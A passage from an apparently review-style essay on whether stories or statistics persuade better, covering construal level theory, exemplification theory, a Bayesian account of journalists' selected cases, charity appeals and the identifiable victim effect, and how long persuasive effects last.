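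Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus reply that the non-narrative message wasn't abstract, because it described the harms of smoking in concrete detail, and that 69% of the students had no close friend who smoked. These are good reasons to expect no difference, but they don't explain why the story did worse for the friend. The change with social distance was only marginally significant, so it may have been chance.

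They also argue that the theory requires only a relative advantage. A story can be less persuasive than a statistic even on the nearer of two issues, as long as the gap is smaller than on the more distant one, because the nearer issue may still feel distant. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory less useful to a writer, who needs to know which message will be more persuasive on a particular issue. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus recommend testing beforehand whether the audience thinks about the issue in concrete or abstract terms.

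### Matching the distance or reducing it

Even if the theory is right, a writer can try to make a distant issue feel closer. *Now or future?* (2019), a study of messages encouraging Chinese women to get vaccinated against HPV, found that stories worked better among people who focus on the present. It suggests using stories when the consequences of a decision are far off, which is the opposite of the matching prediction. The suggestion and the prediction could both be right if a good story makes a distant consequence feel near, as the As-If Machine experiments were designed to do for AI risk.

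Choi and colleagues found that statistics changed attitudes more when they were local. This also fits the matching prediction poorly, since under that prediction stories should gain most from being local. A local figure may persuade more simply because it is more relevant to the reader.

Relevance is hard to separate from distance. In *Time matters* (Kim and Kim, 2018), smokers read about health risks in either the near or the distant future. Those who read about the near future found the risks more personally relevant, thought themselves more susceptible and had stronger intentions to quit. Changing only the date of a harm may therefore also change how likely it seems and how much people think it concerns them.

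### A severe threat that feels remote

Suppose a writer wants to warn people that advanced AI could kill most of humanity. The harm is extremely severe and would affect the reader, so the meta-analysis favours an anecdote. But a reader who thinks the harm is very unlikely, or expects it only in several decades, will probably think about it abstractly, so construal level theory favours a statistic.

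The two recommendations conflict less if severity matters only because it produces strong feelings. Many people can agree that human extinction would be terrible without feeling afraid of it. The severe threats in persuasion experiments are often diseases that readers can easily imagine getting, so their average result may not apply to a severe threat that feels remote.

Severe threats may also make people think concretely even when the threats are distant. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus suggest this as a reason why statistics had no clear lead in the appeal for children in Japan. That appeal is the closest any of these experiments came to a severe but distant threat, though the threat was to other people's children.

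Each of these views predicts a different pattern of results. The table shows which kind of message should be more persuasive in each situation.

| What matters | Severe, near | Severe, remote | Mild, near | Mild, remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only severity | Story | Story | Statistic | Statistic |
| Only distance | Story | Statistic | Story | Statistic |
| Stories need a threat that is both severe and near | Story | Statistic | Statistic | Statistic |
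| Stories need a threat that is either severe or near | Story | Story | Story | Statistic |

In the stomach virus experiments, more people followed the anecdote when a mild illness became more likely, which is some evidence that severity isn't all that matters. But even at the highest risk, 58% of the students in the first drug experiment chose the drug with the better statistics. The students were also weighing two conflicting pieces of evidence, whereas the reader of a warning may see only one.

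To separate the four views, an experimenter would have to vary severity, distance and the kind of evidence independently. For example, participants could read that a software fault might shut down their region's power grid. The outage would either last two hours or last weeks and kill thousands of people. The fault would come either next year or in thirty years, with the same stated probability. Half the participants would then read about one household in an earlier power failure, and the other half would read figures on many such failures.

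The experimenter would need several stories and several sets of figures, so that the result does not depend on one unusually good message. Participants should be young enough to expect to be alive in thirty years. They should also rate how likely and how personally relevant the failure seems, since Kim and Kim's results suggest that the date will affect both. If they rate their worry after learning about the threat but before seeing the story or figures, the experimenter can check whether stories do better among people who are already worried.

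Eight groups of about 700 people, or 5,600 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.15 between the story and the statistic for the severe, remote threat. The differences in the donation and insurance experiments were about that size, and the larger of those experiments had 681 participants.

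## How single cases change estimates of how common something is

A newspaper story about one household's three weeks without electricity may lead readers to overestimate how often long power failures happen, even if it doesn't persuade them to do anything. Exemplification theory, which the communication researchers Zillmann and Brosius set out in a book, describes this kind of error. It predicts that readers will judge how common a problem is mainly from exemplars, the single cases a report uses to illustrate a wider phenomenon, even when the report also gives the base rate for the whole population.

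The explanation builds on the availability heuristic. Zillmann (2020), in *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, argues that people notice and remember dangerous incidents with almost no mental effort, so they recall them more easily than the figures, which are usually more reliable. Worrell (2006), in *Exemplification of Health Messages in the Media*, adds that people treat the cases they remember as a sample of all cases. Someone who remembers four carjackings, two of them fatal, will conclude that carjackings often end in death.

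A case doesn't have to be vivid to have this effect. *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers* (Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase, 2013) found that reports of side effects influenced people even when each report said only that a side effect had occurred. This fits Taylor and Thompson's view that case histories don't owe their influence to vividness. But emotion can matter too. In *Effects of Victim Exemplification in Television News on Viewer Perception* (1996), Aust and Zillmann showed people television reports on food poisoning and handgun violence. Reports with very upset victims made viewers feel more at risk themselves, while reports with calm victims did not.

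The effect also differs from persuasion because the main outcome is an estimate of how common something is. Estimates and opinions can each change without the other. For example, a reader can come to believe that one carjacking in ten is fatal without changing her opinion of any policy.

### Carjackings, farms and a woman on welfare

In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), Gibson and Zillmann tested the theory with a magazine report on carjacking. They wrote four versions with cases that misrepresented the typical carjacking minimally, mildly, substantially or extremely. Readers got either precise or vague base rates.

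People who read the most extreme of four versions of a report on carjacking, in which the victims died, grossly overestimated how often that happens. They also thought carjacking was a more serious national problem than readers of the other three versions did, and precise figures did not reduce this difference. They found the report more upsetting but rated it no less accurate, so they apparently didn't notice that the cases were unusual.

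The abstract reports a difference only for the extreme version, which fits the theory less well. If people simply counted cases, the substantially distorted version should also have made carjacking seem more serious than the minimally distorted one did. The result suggests that the shock of the deaths contributed to readers' concern.

*Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* describes a similar experiment about the minority of American family farms that were in trouble. One version of the news report described only failing farms, while another described failing and successful farms in their true proportions, so its cases matched its figures. Worrell says that in this study the influence of the base rate "clearly pales" beside that of the cases, and she lists Brosius and Bathelt's 1994 experiments among others in which cases outweighed base rates.

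Readers of these reports had to work out for themselves whether the cases were typical, whereas Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) tested what happens when people are told. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, participants read about the hardships of a woman on welfare. The researchers told some of them that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told the rest nothing. Even participants who had been told she was atypical generalised from her to other people on welfare. They were judging what a group is like rather than estimating a percentage, but the mistake is closely related. If a case is atypical, most other cases are different, so it gives people no reason to think the group is more like it.

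People sometimes rely more on base rates than on single cases, as they did when evaluating cars in a 1997 experiment by Krupat and colleagues that Worrell describes. Zillmann's explanation is that reliable figures are very useful to someone choosing a car. Worrell tested this idea with messages about anxiety caused by smoking. She expected exaggerated cases to have the least effect when the issue was important to readers and the information was useful to them. Instead, the cases had an effect when importance and usefulness were both high or both low, but not when one was high and the other low. Nobody had predicted this pattern, and it is hard to explain, so it may be due to chance.

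Readers do use base rates, though often less than they should. *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000) reports a more direct test of this, in which everyone read the same cases. Some readers also got statistics that agreed with the cases, some got statistics that contradicted them, and some got no statistics. The statistics substantially affected readers' judgements. *Exemplars Can Affect Readers’ Judgment About News Story* (Kinnally, Burkett and colleagues, 2014) found that a photograph accompanying a story about hunger in Florida gave readers a less accurate understanding of the facts, and that a pie chart of the base rate corrected part of the error.

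### The pooled results

*Exemplification theory* (Bigsby, Bigman and Martinez Gonzalez, 2019) pooled 26 results from 5,480 people. Messages with exemplars persuaded people more than messages with base rates or without exemplars, with an average effect size of 0.26. This is useful to campaigners, but it barely tests the theory's central prediction, because the outcome was persuasion and not an estimate of frequency. The comparison messages were also mixed, so the figure doesn't show how much more persuasive an exemplar is than a statistic.

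A 2020 meta-analysis from the University of Munich analysed different outcomes separately and found an overall effect of exemplars. The effect appeared strongest where the theory predicts it, in judgements about the world, such as how frequent something is or what the public thinks. But the result became less robust when the researchers accounted for many of the measurements coming from the same studies. Five answers from one group of readers are not five independent pieces of evidence, and treating them as if they were makes the result look more certain than it should.

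### What three victims should do to an estimate

To call a reader's estimate biased, we need some idea of what it should have been. Bayesian statistics provides a standard by describing how a person should change her opinion when she gets new evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks that a medicine harms about 2% of the people who take it. A Beta(2, 98) distribution can represent her opinion. It is roughly the opinion of someone who started out knowing nothing and then saw 100 patients, 2 of whom were harmed, and its mean is 2/(2 + 98), or 2%. She then reads an article about three patients, all of whom the medicine harmed. Her new opinion about the true rate, θ, should follow this rule:

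new opinion of θ ∝ old opinion of θ × probability of reading about three harmed patients if the rate is θ

If the journalist picked three patients at random, the probability that all three were harmed is θ³, where θ is the rate of harm. This probability is a thousand times higher if the rate is 10% than if it is 1%, so the article is strong evidence for a higher rate. Each harmed patient adds one to the first number in the reader's distribution, which changes from Beta(2, 98) to Beta(5, 98). The reader's estimate rises from 2% to 5/103, or about 4.9%.

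But a journalist writing about harm looks for people who were harmed. If a million people take the medicine, she can find three victims whether the rate is 1% or 10%. The probability of such an article is then close to 1 at either rate, so the reader's estimate should stay at 2%. The article rules out only a rate so low that there would be fewer than three victims, which the reader already considered extremely unlikely.

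She may not know how the journalist chose the patients, but the article is a strong clue. Given what she originally believed, three patients picked at random would all have been harmed only about once in 43,000 tries. Even if she was 99% sure before reading the article that the journalist picked patients at random, she should now be about 99.8% sure that the journalist picked them because they were harmed.

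The less a reader knew beforehand, the larger her error will be if she mistakes chosen cases for random ones. In each row of the table, her starting estimate is 2%, but the amount of evidence behind it differs.

| Evidence behind the 2% | Estimate after three victims, treated as random |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to 10 patients | 24.6% |
| Equivalent to 100 patients | 4.9% |
| Equivalent to 10,000 patients | 2.03% |

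The first row may help to explain the carjacking result. Most readers know little about carjacking, so reading about a few deaths could raise their estimates enormously. The last row shows that if an article cites a study of 10,000 patients, three more patients should make almost no difference, even to a reader who wrongly thinks the three are a random sample. A reader who still greatly overestimates how common something is after seeing a precise and trustworthy base rate has therefore made two mistakes, thinking the journalist chose the cases at random and giving three cases too much weight against thousands.

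### Vaccine side effects on a bulletin board

Biased selections of cases are common in debates about vaccines. Haase, Betsch and Renkewitz (2015) note in *Source Credibility and the Biasing Effect of Narrative Information* that anti-vaccination activists often publish stories of alleged side effects online.

In *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks* (Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues, 2011), participants saw the stated risk of side effects and then ten posts on a simulated bulletin board. In the first experiment, one, two or four of the posts reported a side effect. The more of these reports people saw, the riskier they thought the vaccine was and the less they intended to get it.

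The second experiment also varied the statistic, with a stated risk of 20% or 40%. Either two or four of the ten posts reported a side effect, and the posts varied in how emotional and how detailed they were. Emotional posts raised perceived risk more, but detail made no difference, which is more evidence that vivid description isn't essential.

The number of bad posts influenced people more than the statistic did. If the statistic came from a study of 100 patients and the posts came from ten more patients picked at random, the study should have counted ten times as much as the posts. Raising the stated risk from 20% to 40% should then have raised a reader's estimate by about 18 percentage points, and two more bad posts should have raised it by about 2.

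Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman suggest that people give every piece of information the same weight, an explanation they call encounter frequency theory. Ten posts would then count ten times as much as one statistic about thousands of patients.

A later experiment at the University of Erfurt shows that this can't be true of every kind of judgement. The 277 students read that a vaccine's risk of side effects was 5% or 40%, then read 20 posts, of which 1 or 8 reported a side effect. Some students first estimated the probability of a side effect as a percentage, while others first marked how risky the vaccine was on a line without numbers. The table gives standardised regression coefficients for how strongly the stated risk and the posts influenced their answers. The last column uses the ratio of the two coefficients to show how large a study would have to be to justify giving its statistic that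 much weight relative to 20 random patients.

| First question | Influence of statistic | Influence of posts | Equivalent study size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, as a percentage | .81 | .15 | about 108 patients |
| Riskiness, on a line | .29 | .43 | about 13 patients |

The percentage estimates look fairly sensible. The posts did not affect the percentages given by students who were confident with numbers. On the line, though, the posts had more influence than the statistic. About 96% of the students could still repeat the statistic afterwards, so forgetting can't explain this.

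The contrast is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. A student who has just read "40%" can repeat it when asked for a percentage, whatever she thinks. Riskiness also depends on how bad the side effects are, not just how likely, and only the posts described them, so it was reasonable for students to give the posts more weight when judging risk.

Still, when the researchers used all the measures together to predict whether students intended to get vaccinated, only the perceived risk marked on the line helped. A campaign that only checks whether its readers know the correct percentage could therefore miss the stories' effect on their decisions. Asking for the percentage first is a partial remedy. Among students who estimated it before marking the line, the statistic had about three times as much influence on the line as the posts (.51 against .16).

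### Deaths in the news and deaths among friends

If cases in the media distort people's estimates, the distortion should be visible outside the laboratory, and psychologists long thought it was. In a 1978 study, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to estimate how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Newspaper coverage seemed to be responsible. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but newspapers reported it 9.6 times as often.

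In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed these data together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. He ranked causes of death by how many people they killed, how much media attention they received and how many people participants thought they killed. In all three countries, the media gave too much attention to dramatic causes. Across the three studies, this distortion was about ten places in a ranking of 41 causes. The distortion in people's estimates was only about one place, and the data were more consistent with none. Only the original American study showed a reliable distortion in people's estimates.

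The estimates did follow the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. These deaths are a much better sample than those in the news because they aren't selected for being dramatic, and Pachur found no sign that people recalled the dramatic ones more than the quiet ones. He suggests that people discount cases from the media because they know the media are a poor guide to frequency, much as the Bayesian reader discounts the journalist's three victims.

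This is a serious problem for a strong version of exemplification theory, though it doesn't overturn the experiments. Most adults have known someone with heart disease or cancer, but few know several people whose cars were stolen at gunpoint. On an unfamiliar subject, the cases in a report may be the only ones a reader has. Pachur also compared ranks, so he would have missed an error that left the order of the causes unchanged. He asked only about frequency, and he allows that the media may still affect how risky something feels. In Erfurt, the posts influenced that judgement more than any other.

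### When a case is good evidence

Relying on cases can be reasonable if the reader has reason to think they are typical. People normally assume that what they are told is relevant, so participants in an experiment may assume that the 20 posts they are shown deserve attention. A newspaper reader may likewise trust a journalist to pick typical cases. That reader misjudges how journalists choose cases but doesn't misunderstand statistics, so a sentence explaining how the journalist found the cases might help. Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase concluded that disclaimers may reduce the influence of side-effect reports, though Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's results suggest that a label alone won't always be enough.

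Cases also deserve more weight when the base rate is unreliable. Suppose a register records harm in 0.2% of patients who take a medicine, but includes only the cases that doctors report. Without using the register, a journalist finds ten patients with confirmed reactions, and nine of them aren't in it. Those ten patients are good evidence that the register misses most cases, and that the true rate could be nearer 2%. The journalist chose them because they were harmed, but that doesn't bias the estimate, since the question is what share of harmed patients the register contains. Finding them through a support group for people whose doctors had ignored them would bias it.

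A single case can also prove that something is possible without showing that it is frequent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a medicine never causes a certain reaction, and a 50% chance that it does so at a rate described by Beta(2, 98), which has a mean of 2%. Her overall estimate of the rate is 1%. One confirmed case, however the journalist found it, rules out the first possibility and raises her estimate to 2%. A second and a third case found in the same way should not change her estimate, because she already knows that the reaction happens and still doesn't know how many patients took the medicine without harm.

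## Putting a story and a statistic in the same message

If a writer worries that one victim's story will mislead readers about how common a harm is, they can print the statistic next to it. How readers interpret the message then depends partly on how the story relates to the statistic. The table shows three possibilities, using Joan's story and the California figures. The figure of two in a hundred is invented.

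| How they fit | Example |
|---|---|
| The story illustrates the statistic | Half of the crack users in the study left school. Joan was one of them. |
| The statistic is about something else | Joan was in jail within a year. Half of the crack users in the study left school. |
| The statistic corrects the story | Joan was in jail within a year. That happens to two in a hundred students who try crack. |

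In arguments about vaccines, people often use a statistic to correct a story. *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* describes an experiment in which some people read a parent's story about a child's bad reaction to the measles vaccine, and some of those also read an expert's message with statistics in favour of vaccination. A writer who corrects a story this way wants the statistic to outweigh it, while a writer who illustrates a statistic with a story wants the two to work together.

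### Evidence that agrees

There is good reason to expect a story and a statistic to work well together, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A single case is easy to follow, but a reader can dismiss it as a fluke or answer it with another case, such as a smoker who lived to ninety-nine. A percentage is harder to answer, because few people know a rival percentage, but it is also harder to picture. When a message includes both, the percentage shows that the case is not a fluke, and the case shows what the percentage means for somebody's life. If this is right, a message with both should persuade more than a message with only one.

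Allen and colleagues tested this on 1,270 students using 15 messages on topics such as the validity of the Scholastic Aptitude Test and women's use of cosmetics. Each message came in four versions of about the same length, so the combined version had no advantage in length. The last column below shows the published averages converted into effect sizes.

| Evidence in the message | Average attitude score | d compared with no evidence |
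|---|---|---|
| None | 17.22 | – |
| Story | 17.32 | 0.02 |
| Statistic | 17.58 | 0.07 |
| Both | 17.91 | 0.13 |

Allen and colleagues correctly predicted the order of the averages and concluded that a persuader should use both kinds of evidence. But the differences are tiny. The combined version beat the statistic alone by a d of about 0.06, and an experiment would need nearly 4,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. Allen and colleagues had about 320, and tested only the predicted ranking as a whole, not the gaps between particular versions.

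Even the test of the ranking is weaker than it looks. The reported correlation between the ranking and students' attitudes is .081, but the published averages and standard deviations can't produce a correlation above about .07, whatever the sizes of the four groups. If the groups were equal, the correlation would be about .05, which just misses statistical significance (p = .07). The safest reading is that adding a story to a statistic did no harm and may have helped slightly.

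Research on HPV vaccination is also mixed. According to the review *Vaccine communication*, messages that combined a story with statistics about HPV made people feel more susceptible to the virus than either did alone. But in a randomised trial with Japanese mothers, *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients' and Mothers' Narratives*, adding a story from a patient or a patient's mother to the statistics made no significant difference to attitudes or to intentions to have a daughter vaccinated. With or without a story, the statistics did better than no message. The mothers who got only statistics started with the strongest intentions, which may have hidden a small benefit from the stories.

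### Evidence that conflicts

*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) found a much clearer effect when the story went against the statistic. Participants read about an invented trial in which injections of vitamin B-12 had worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some then read about Jamie, a patient in the trial. In one version the injection reduced her symptoms, and in another it neither helped nor caused side effects.

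Jamie's result should not have mattered, because the trial's statistics already included it. When the treatment worked for her, her story made no difference. When it failed, people thought the treatment was less effective and were less willing to try it or give it to their children. Adding a second patient, for whom the treatment had worked, did not reliably undo this. In a larger experiment with 1,539 people, some participants saw a diagram of 100 figures, coloured to show how many patients the treatment helped, with one of the failures circled as Jamie. The diagram raised belief in the treatment by about two-thirds as much as Jamie's failed treatment lowered it, but her story lowered belief just as much with the diagram as without it.

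Participants may simply have assumed that the experimenters would not mention Jamie unless she was relevant. Line and colleagues reject this explanation because her success had no effect, and they see the result as a sign that negative cases carry special weight. Simple arithmetic offers another possibility. Suppose a reader gives Jamie's case a tenth of the weight and the statistic the rest:

- if the injection worked for Jamie, the estimate is 0.9 × 87.3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 88.6%
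- if it failed, the estimate is 0.9 × 87.3% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 78.6%

Her success raises the reader's estimate by about 1.3 points and her failure lowers it by 8.7, although the reader makes the same mistake both times. An experiment could easily miss the smaller shift. So readers may still be assuming that her story is relevant despite the asymmetry, and they needn't be especially sensitive to bad news to produce it.

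The same arithmetic works the other way round for a rare harm. If a disease affects 2% of people, a reader who gives one victim's story a tenth of the weight and the statistic the rest will put the risk at nearly 12%. This may be why the combined HPV messages made people feel more susceptible. Some of that increase, which a campaigner would count as success, may come from the same error that leads readers of news reports to judge from the cases and neglect the base rate.

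Arithmetic can't explain every case of this asymmetry. *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support*, from the British behavioural research programme BR-UK, describes an experiment in which over 300 people judged six unpopular policies, such as a tax on meat and a limit on household energy use. Neither a favourable statistic nor a favourable anecdote improved their opinions. An unfavourable anecdote lowered both support and belief that the policy would work, but adding a favourable statistic reduced this effect. *Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support*, which seems to come from the same project, covers three experiments with 901 people.

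Support among people who already doubted these policies should have had more room to rise than to fall. But the unfavourable anecdotes went beyond describing a single case. The one about energy limits included the argument that rich households would buy their way out of the limits, which is a general reason to expect the policy to fail. A statistic showing that the policy reduces energy use rebuts part of that argument but doesn't address the complaint about fairness.

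### One hungry child and three million others

The best-known evidence against combining a story with statistics comes from charity appeals. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children and a chance to donate some of the money. In one experiment, 159 people each got one of three letters. One had a photograph and short description of a hungry African girl. Another had statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The third had both.

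People gave $2.38 on average when the letter described only the girl, $1.14 when it gave only the statistics and $1.43 when it included both. Adding the statistics to the girl's story cut donations by 95 cents, or about half a standard deviation. This is evidence against the idea that the two kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses, because the combined letter should then have raised the most.

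Small and colleagues' explanation is that people give to one child because they feel sympathy, and that analytic thought displaces the feeling without putting anything in its place. Numbers make people think analytically, so they lose the sympathy they had for the girl and gain none for the three million. Two of their other experiments tried to produce analytic thought without adding statistics to the girl's letter:

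- A short lesson on how people respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics cut donations for the girl from $2.83 to $1.36. Donations after the statistical letter barely changed ($1.17 without the lesson, $1.26 with it).
- People who had just done some arithmetic problems gave $1.19 for the girl, while people who had just answered questions about their feelings gave $2.34. Donations after the statistical letter were about $1.50 in both groups.

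Another explanation is that the statistics make a gift look too small to matter. The lesson doesn't clearly separate the two explanations, because it mentioned the thousands of children who would die in car accidents that year. The arithmetic is a better test, since its problems were about things like the speed of a moving object. But every group in that experiment did a preliminary task, so the gap could have arisen because the questions about feelings raised donations. The lesson also did not significantly change how sympathetic or upset people said they felt, though it should have if it worked by reducing sympathy.

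Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, ran a similar experiment with real money. They paid 168 people in Oregon $14 each and asked them to donate to a child in Africa. Half of the participants saw a photograph of the child and learned that she was called Rokia and was seven years old. Half also read that the child was one of 20,000 needy children in the same region.

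| Appeal | Small and colleagues (out of $5) | Dickert and colleagues (out of $14) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified child | $2.38 | $2.76 |
| Identified child with statistics | $1.43 | $2.71 |
| Statistics alone | $1.14 | – |

This time the statistic made almost no difference to donations for the identified child. With 42 people per version, the estimate is rough, and the true drop could have been as much as $1.60. The statistic also differed from those in Small and colleagues' letter. "One of 20,000" describes children like Rokia, so her case illustrates it, whereas the letter included figures such as the fall in Zambia's maize harvest.

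Dickert and colleagues found some support for the drop-in-the-bucket explanation. People who read the statistic rated the impact of a gift slightly lower (2.59 against 3.04 on a seven-point scale, p = .08), and people who rated the impact lower gave less. But people may have rated the impact low to justify a decision they had already made, as may also have happened with perceived risk in the hepatitis experiment.

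The charity results are easier to reconcile with the persuasion results if we consider what each statistic is evidence for. In a message claiming that drugs ruin lives, a high dropout rate supports the claim. In an appeal for one girl, the number of other hungry children doesn't show that a gift will help her, and may suggest that it will achieve little. A figure showing that nine in ten children in the programme reached a healthy weight would support the request. That figure should still reduce donations if Small and colleagues are right that statistics reduce giving by prompting analytic thought, but should increase them if the problem is that donors think their gift will achieve little.

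### Whether the identifiable victim effect is real

All of this assumes the identifiable victim effect, in which one identified person attracts more help than unnamed or statistical victims. The effect did not appear in Dickert and colleagues' experiment. People gave $3.26 to the unnamed child when no statistic was shown, slightly more than they gave to Rokia.

A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found an average r of .05 (confidence interval .003 to .10), or a d of about 0.10. The average r was .10 when the appeal identified a single victim and slightly negative when it identified a group. The effect appeared most reliable when the appeal showed a photograph of a child who was not to blame for being poor. The kind of appeal that charities already use therefore has a small advantage, much smaller than the gap of more than a dollar that Small and colleagues found.

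Maier and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on even that. When they reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for publication bias, the average r fell to .002. The three studies with the most statistical power, including one with 12,802 participants, had all found effects close to zero. Maier and colleagues also repeated Small and colleagues' work, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public database of replications, records this replication as a failure. Identifiability explained between 0 and 0.3% of the variation in donations (a d of at most about 0.11), compared with 6% in Small and colleagues' first experiment.

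Hypothetical donations are a limitation, because promising imaginary money costs nothing. A replication of a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov has the same limitation. Its 1,835 American participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected how much people said they would give, or how much sympathy and distress they reported.

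An identifiable victim may still raise real donations a little in some appeals. But there is no longer good evidence for a large general effect, so there is little effect for added statistics to remove. The finding that statistics reduce donations therefore rests mainly on one experiment with about 53 people per letter. That experiment measured donations, whereas some experiments on policy have found that stories about individuals win less support for helping people than statistics about the whole problem do. This is a further reason not to assume that identifiable victims will help a message about AI risk, a question Ward tested directly.

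### One message in two orders

Allen and colleagues ended by asking whether the story or the statistic should come first. None of the experiments described here compared the two orders directly, so the evidence is indirect. Suppose a town wants residents to prepare for power failures, and has records of the 4,000 homes that lost power in its last big storm, half of them for at least three days.

To choose a typical case, the town could list the homes by how long they lost power and pick one at random from near the middle. The household should also be ordinary in other ways. One with a child on a ventilator would mislead readers even if its power was off for exactly three days.

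With the story first, the message might be:

> The Harrises' lights went out on Tuesday night. By Thursday they had thrown away everything in the freezer and were all sleeping in one room. The power came back late on Friday. Of the 4,000 homes that lost power in the storm, half were without it for at least three days. We chose the Harrises because the length of their outage was near the middle of the range.

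With the statistic first, it might be:

> Of the 4,000 homes that lost power in the storm, half were without it for at least three days. We chose the Harrises because the length of their outage was near the middle. Their lights went out on Tuesday night. By Thursday they had thrown away everything in the freezer and were all sleeping in one room. The power came back late on Friday.

If the town mainly wants people to act, the arithmetic experiment is a reason to put the Harrises' story before the numbers, since calculating first may weaken the response to a person in trouble. This is weak evidence, because reading one figure takes far less thought than solving five problems, and people may stock up on batteries for reasons other than sympathy.

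The Erfurt experiment on vaccine risk is a reason to put the statistic first if the town mainly wants accurate estimates. Estimating the probability of a side effect first made students rely more on the statistic when they judged the vaccine's risk. But the students had to write down a percentage, and a resident skimming a leaflet won't make a similar estimate unless the leaflet includes a question about how long the typical home was without power.

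Changing the order would not fix a badly chosen case. Reading about Jamie's failure lowered participants' belief in the injections even though they had read the trial's result first. In another experiment, on HPV testing, epidurals and hormonal contraceptive devices, Line and colleagues put real negative anecdotes before a detailed decision aid, and the anecdotes still had an effect. A story about a family whose power was off for three weeks would probably distort residents' estimates wherever it appeared in the leaflet. The town could test the effect of order by sending the two versions to random halves of its residents, but it would need about 1,600 replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1.

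## How long the effects last

A resident who reads the town's leaflet in May may not lose power until November, so the leaflet helps her only if some of its effect lasts until then. Most of the experiments described so far don't show whether effects last that long, because participants answered the questions within minutes of reading.

### Three patterns

Suppose a message raises people's estimate of a risk by 10 percentage points, compared with people who didn't read it. A month later, the difference might have shrunk to 3 points (decay), stayed at 10 (persistence), or grown to 14, which psychologists call a sleeper effect.

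A story's lead over a plainer message can grow even while both effects shrink. If a story's effect falls from 10 points to 6 and a statistic's falls from 10 to 3, the story gains a 3-point lead. Researchers call a rise in a message's own effect an "absolute" sleeper effect to distinguish it from this case.

Oschatz and Marker explain why a story's effects might fade faster than those of other messages, and why they might last longer. People absorbed in a story think less about its arguments, and opinions that people form without much thought tend not to last. But a reader may keep thinking about the characters for days, which could slow the fading or even strengthen the effect.

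### Why the sleeper effect is hard to reproduce

The usual explanation of the sleeper effect is that people forget the reason to distrust a message before they forget the message itself. Suppose a claim would raise readers' estimates by 12 points on its own, but distrust of the source takes away 9, leaving 3. Two weeks later, the claim on its own would raise estimates by only 8 points. The overall effect will have doubled to 6 points if distrust now takes away only 2, but shrunk to 2 points if distrust still takes away 6.

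So the effect appears only if distrust holds back most of the persuasion at first and then fades much faster than the claim does. An experimenter who gets the timing slightly wrong will see ordinary decay, which helps explain why so many attempts to reproduce it have failed.

A rise in an effect over time is also harder to detect than the effect itself, because it is a difference between two differences. If different people answer at each time, detecting a rise from d = 0.2 to d = 0.3 with 80% power takes about 3,100 people in each of four groups. Questioning the same people twice takes far fewer people, but some of them will remember their first answer and repeat it.

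Fiction is a promising place to look, because readers know that novelists make things up. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007), 81 people read either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs straight away, and an even larger one in a group that answered two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter conclude that readers had absorbed the claims into their general knowledge. The results also fit the explanation based on forgetting, because someone who forgets that a claim came from a novel loses that reason to doubt it.

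The experiment had only about 20 people in each of four groups, so a simple comparison would need a rise of nearly 0.9 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If the rise is real, it is probably smaller than the one observed.

Appel and Mara (2013) cite two further papers, from 2008 and 2011, as evidence that the influence of fiction can still be strong after a delay. Strong influence after two weeks is good evidence of persistence, but it is evidence of a sleeper effect only if the influence was weaker at the start.

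### Stories and other messages over several months

Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis covers 14 studies in which people received a single narrative or non-narrative message and its effects were measured immediately and again later. The delay ranged from 1 to 180 days and averaged 62. All but two studies were about health. The table shows the narrative version's advantage over the non-narrative version in standard deviations, with confidence intervals in brackets.

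| Outcome | At once | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Attitude | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intention | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | – | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |
| All outcomes | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |

Narratives had a larger effect than the comparison messages on attitudes and intentions at both times. At the later time they also had a larger effect on behaviour, though that figure comes from only four studies. They had no reliable advantage on beliefs at either time. The result for attitudes is the opposite of the popular summary, in which statistics have the advantage, but few of the comparison messages were purely statistical. They included brochures, informational videos and an interview with an expert.

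Oschatz and Marker interpret the steady overall lead as a sign that both kinds of message fade equally. That holds only if both lose the same amount. If effects of 0.40 and 0.24 each fall by half, the lead also halves, from 0.16 to 0.08. A steady lead could just as well mean that neither effect faded, or that the narratives kept a larger share of theirs. We can't tell which happened because the comparison leaves out people who received no message.

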